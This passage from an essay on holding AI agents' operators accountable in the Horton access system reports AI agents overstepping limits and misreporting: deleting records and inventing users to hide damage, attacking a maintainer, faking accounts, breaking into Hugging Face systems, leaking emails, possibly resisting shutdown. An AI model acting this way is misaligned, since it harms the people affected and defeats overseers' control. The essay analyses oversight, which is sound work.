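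Some legal scholars have suggested treating AI providers like employers, who must pay for harm their employees cause within the scope of employment. Courts determine that scope partly by asking whether the employee's mistake was foreseeable and whether the employee was acting for personal reasons. For example, drunkenness during working hours can fall within the scope of employment for sailors but not for truck drivers. Cheong and colleagues think these tests work poorly for software, which does not get drunk or tired and has no personal motives.

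These are good reasons not to make the agent itself liable, but weaker reasons to stop tracking responsibility. Cheong and colleagues want liability to fall on whoever can best manage the risk. They also call for better technical records, so that investigators can work out who shaped an agent's behaviour and when. Horton's logs would supply part of those records.

### Cutting off access without punishment

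Horton uses blame only to decide whose access to suspend. When Carol shuts off S6, Dave's agent can no longer edit her file, whether or not the agent cares about being blamed. SecureWorld's opinion article *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026) makes the same point with the example of a dog that bites. The owner is at fault, and removing the dog protects other people without punishing the dog.

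Kolt counts ending the relationship as a form of enforcement, but warns that it may be costly and that some agents may be able to resist being shut down. Resisting shutdown would not help Dave's agent keep its access, because Carol only has to disable an object on her own system. Ending the relationship could still be costly for her if she relied on Dave's translations.

The speed of AI agents is a more serious difficulty. Bucci and colleagues argue that reactive systems designed around human mistakes cannot keep up with them. The number of harmful actions before Carol responds is roughly:

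harmful actions = actions per minute × minutes until Carol responds

If Carol takes ten minutes to respond, a person making two bad edits a minute will have made 20, and an agent making 300 a minute will have made 3,000. If her stubs allow only five edits a minute, the agent will have made 50, which is a manageable number to reverse, but Carol would have to add this limit herself.

Even an immediate response is useless if Carol suspends only an agent that has already finished.

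### A subagent is another name for its operator

Carol holds an introducer responsible for a newcomer until she has evidence that the two are independent. She may eventually find such evidence if the newcomer is a person. But a subagent that Dave started is in effect a pseudonym for Dave, however briefly it runs, because he chose its instructions and gave it its access. Carol should therefore never find evidence that it is independent of him.

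Suppose Dave runs 200 agents one after another. He introduces each to Carol through S6, under its own Who, and each makes one bad edit before it finishes. If Carol suspends only the agents, she will shut off 200 stubs without preventing any of the bad edits. If she holds Dave responsible and shuts off S6 after the third bad edit, the remaining 197 agents cannot get access.

This agrees with the comparison to a car. Bucci and colleagues themselves say that the identity of the prompter or the model provider matters when a malicious person can keep starting new agents, rather than the identity of each agent. Their claim that responsibility tracking loses nearly all its benefit is therefore reasonable for a log that names only agents, but too strong for one that also records who introduced them.

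They also want information about the responsible party to be kept where an agent cannot lose or forge it. They compare the unreliable alternative to taping a name to the agent's back. Horton does well here because the label is on Carol's stub, in Carol's system, where Dave's agent cannot change it.

But the label helps only if the agent arrives through an introduction. In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer (AISI 2026). An agent using Horton could create as many Whos as it liked, but it would have to introduce each one through a stub it already had, so Carol could trace it back to the agent's operator. On a service where anyone can open an account, nothing would connect the new accounts to the operator.

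### An operator who can pay or be excluded

Holding Dave responsible is most useful if he has money, customers or access that he wants to keep. He then has a reason to restrict what his agents can do, even if they don't care about being cut off.

Kolt recommends assigning liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Basing liability on how much control people exercised could encourage them to supervise their agents less. Kolt also suggests adapting a rule that makes principals liable when their negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent causes harm. Under such a rule, Dave would be at fault for letting a translation agent edit files without any checks, even though his prompt was innocent.

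Carol also needs less justification to suspend Dave than a court would need to make him pay. She can cut off his access while he looks for the fault, without accusing him of doing anything wrong. This answers much of the worry about fairness, although Dave could still lose a customer because of a suspension.

Sometimes the person who gave the instructions is also the victim. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an investor who gave a coding agent important restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives and invented 4,000 users to hide the damage. Huang argues that the further a result is from the human's decision, the harder it is to say that the human authorised it. Under Kolt's test, the agent's supplier seems a better candidate for liability than the investor.

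American agency law generally limits a principal's liability for negligence to foreseeable harm, and Kolt is unsure whether this limit suits AI agents whose behaviour is so unpredictable. Victims may bear the cost of an agent's most surprising mistakes if courts keep the limit, but a careful operator may have to pay for harm nobody could have expected if courts drop it.

People have to identify an operator before they can decide what that operator owes. Huang reports that only 28% of organisations deploying autonomous AI can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor.

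### An agent that nobody claimed

In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him, and Willison (2026) drew attention to the dispute on his blog. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, nobody had claimed the agent a few days later. He could see the account it used but not who was behind it.

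The operator eventually came forward anonymously. According to a later post by Shambaugh, the operator said the agent had its own accounts and used models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the agent's post before it appeared.

Shambaugh thought there was a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI agent. The case illustrates Karp's distinction. Outsiders can't be sure who decided to attack Shambaugh, but the person behind the account should answer for it in all three cases.

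Horton would have done little to help Shambaugh. It records only messages that pass through its own references. The agent did not need a reference from Shambaugh to write about him on a public website, so he had no stub to shut off.

If matplotlib had accepted code only through Horton, the project's log could have recorded the agent's Who and the Who of anybody who introduced it. But open-source projects usually accept contributions from strangers. If nobody had introduced the agent, the project would have had the agent's Who but no record of the operator.

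The company hosting the blog could have made better use of Horton by giving the operator a stub and requiring the operator to introduce the agent through it. The company could then have suspended the operator and every agent the operator had introduced. Shambaugh would still have needed the company's help, and the operator's Who would have revealed a name only if the company had checked it. An ordinary account with a verified owner would have been almost as useful.

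In another incident that July, the operator was identified. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure, which hosts AI models and datasets. Less than a week later, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted the agent was its own. A company like OpenAI can pay for damage and change how it tests its agents. Horton would not have helped to identify OpenAI either, because it relies on introductions and an intruder breaks in without one.

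### New names and damage that lasts

If Carol has excluded Dave, he can try to return under a new Who, with Erin answering for him as his introducer. Each time he misbehaves and Carol stops accepting introductions from the person who vouched for him, he will have to find somebody else to do it.

A service that is open to strangers has no such protection. It could require a deposit from newcomers or limit them to actions it can reverse. Both measures would also burden honest newcomers, and Horton includes neither, so the service would have to add them.

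Suspending an agent also comes too late when the harm can't be undone. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, and shutting it down could not make those people forget what they had read. Cheong and colleagues describe another agent that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive information, including medical records and bank details, after someone other than its owner said the matter was urgent. Knowing whom to blame would not make the emails private again. To prevent the disclosure, the owner needed to keep the agent away from the emails or put something like Karp's enforcer between the agent and anyone asking for them.

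Running many agents at once makes this worse. Reactive control works only if a system can survive a first offence, but 200 agents working at the same time could each commit one before Carol reacts to any of them. She would have to limit both what each agent can do and how many agents one operator can introduce at a time.

### When several parties contribute

Horton's logs do not include the company that trained an agent's model or wrote its software, unless that company is also a party to the exchange. Even a perfect record of introductions would therefore omit some of the people whom Kolt and Cheong et al. consider possible sources of harm.

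Suppose Bob and Dave run separate businesses but use the same faulty model, and both agents damage Carol's files. Carol has good evidence that Bob and Dave are independent, so she blames each for his own agent and suspends them both. This stops the damage, but she may then replace them with Erin, whose agent uses the same model, because evidence that people are independent is not evidence that their agents will make different mistakes.

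Carol could ask operators which model each agent uses, then look for patterns in her log. She would have to trust their answers, which could quickly go out of date if an operator switched models as often as the operator in the matplotlib case did.

Cheong and colleagues suggest that when harm leads to a lawsuit, the law could sometimes impose liability without proof of fault, or shift the burden of proof onto a defendant who controls the evidence. Such rules could help Carol bring a claim against a model provider that does not appear in her log. She would still have to show which model the agent used, and the best record of that is probably on Dave's computer.
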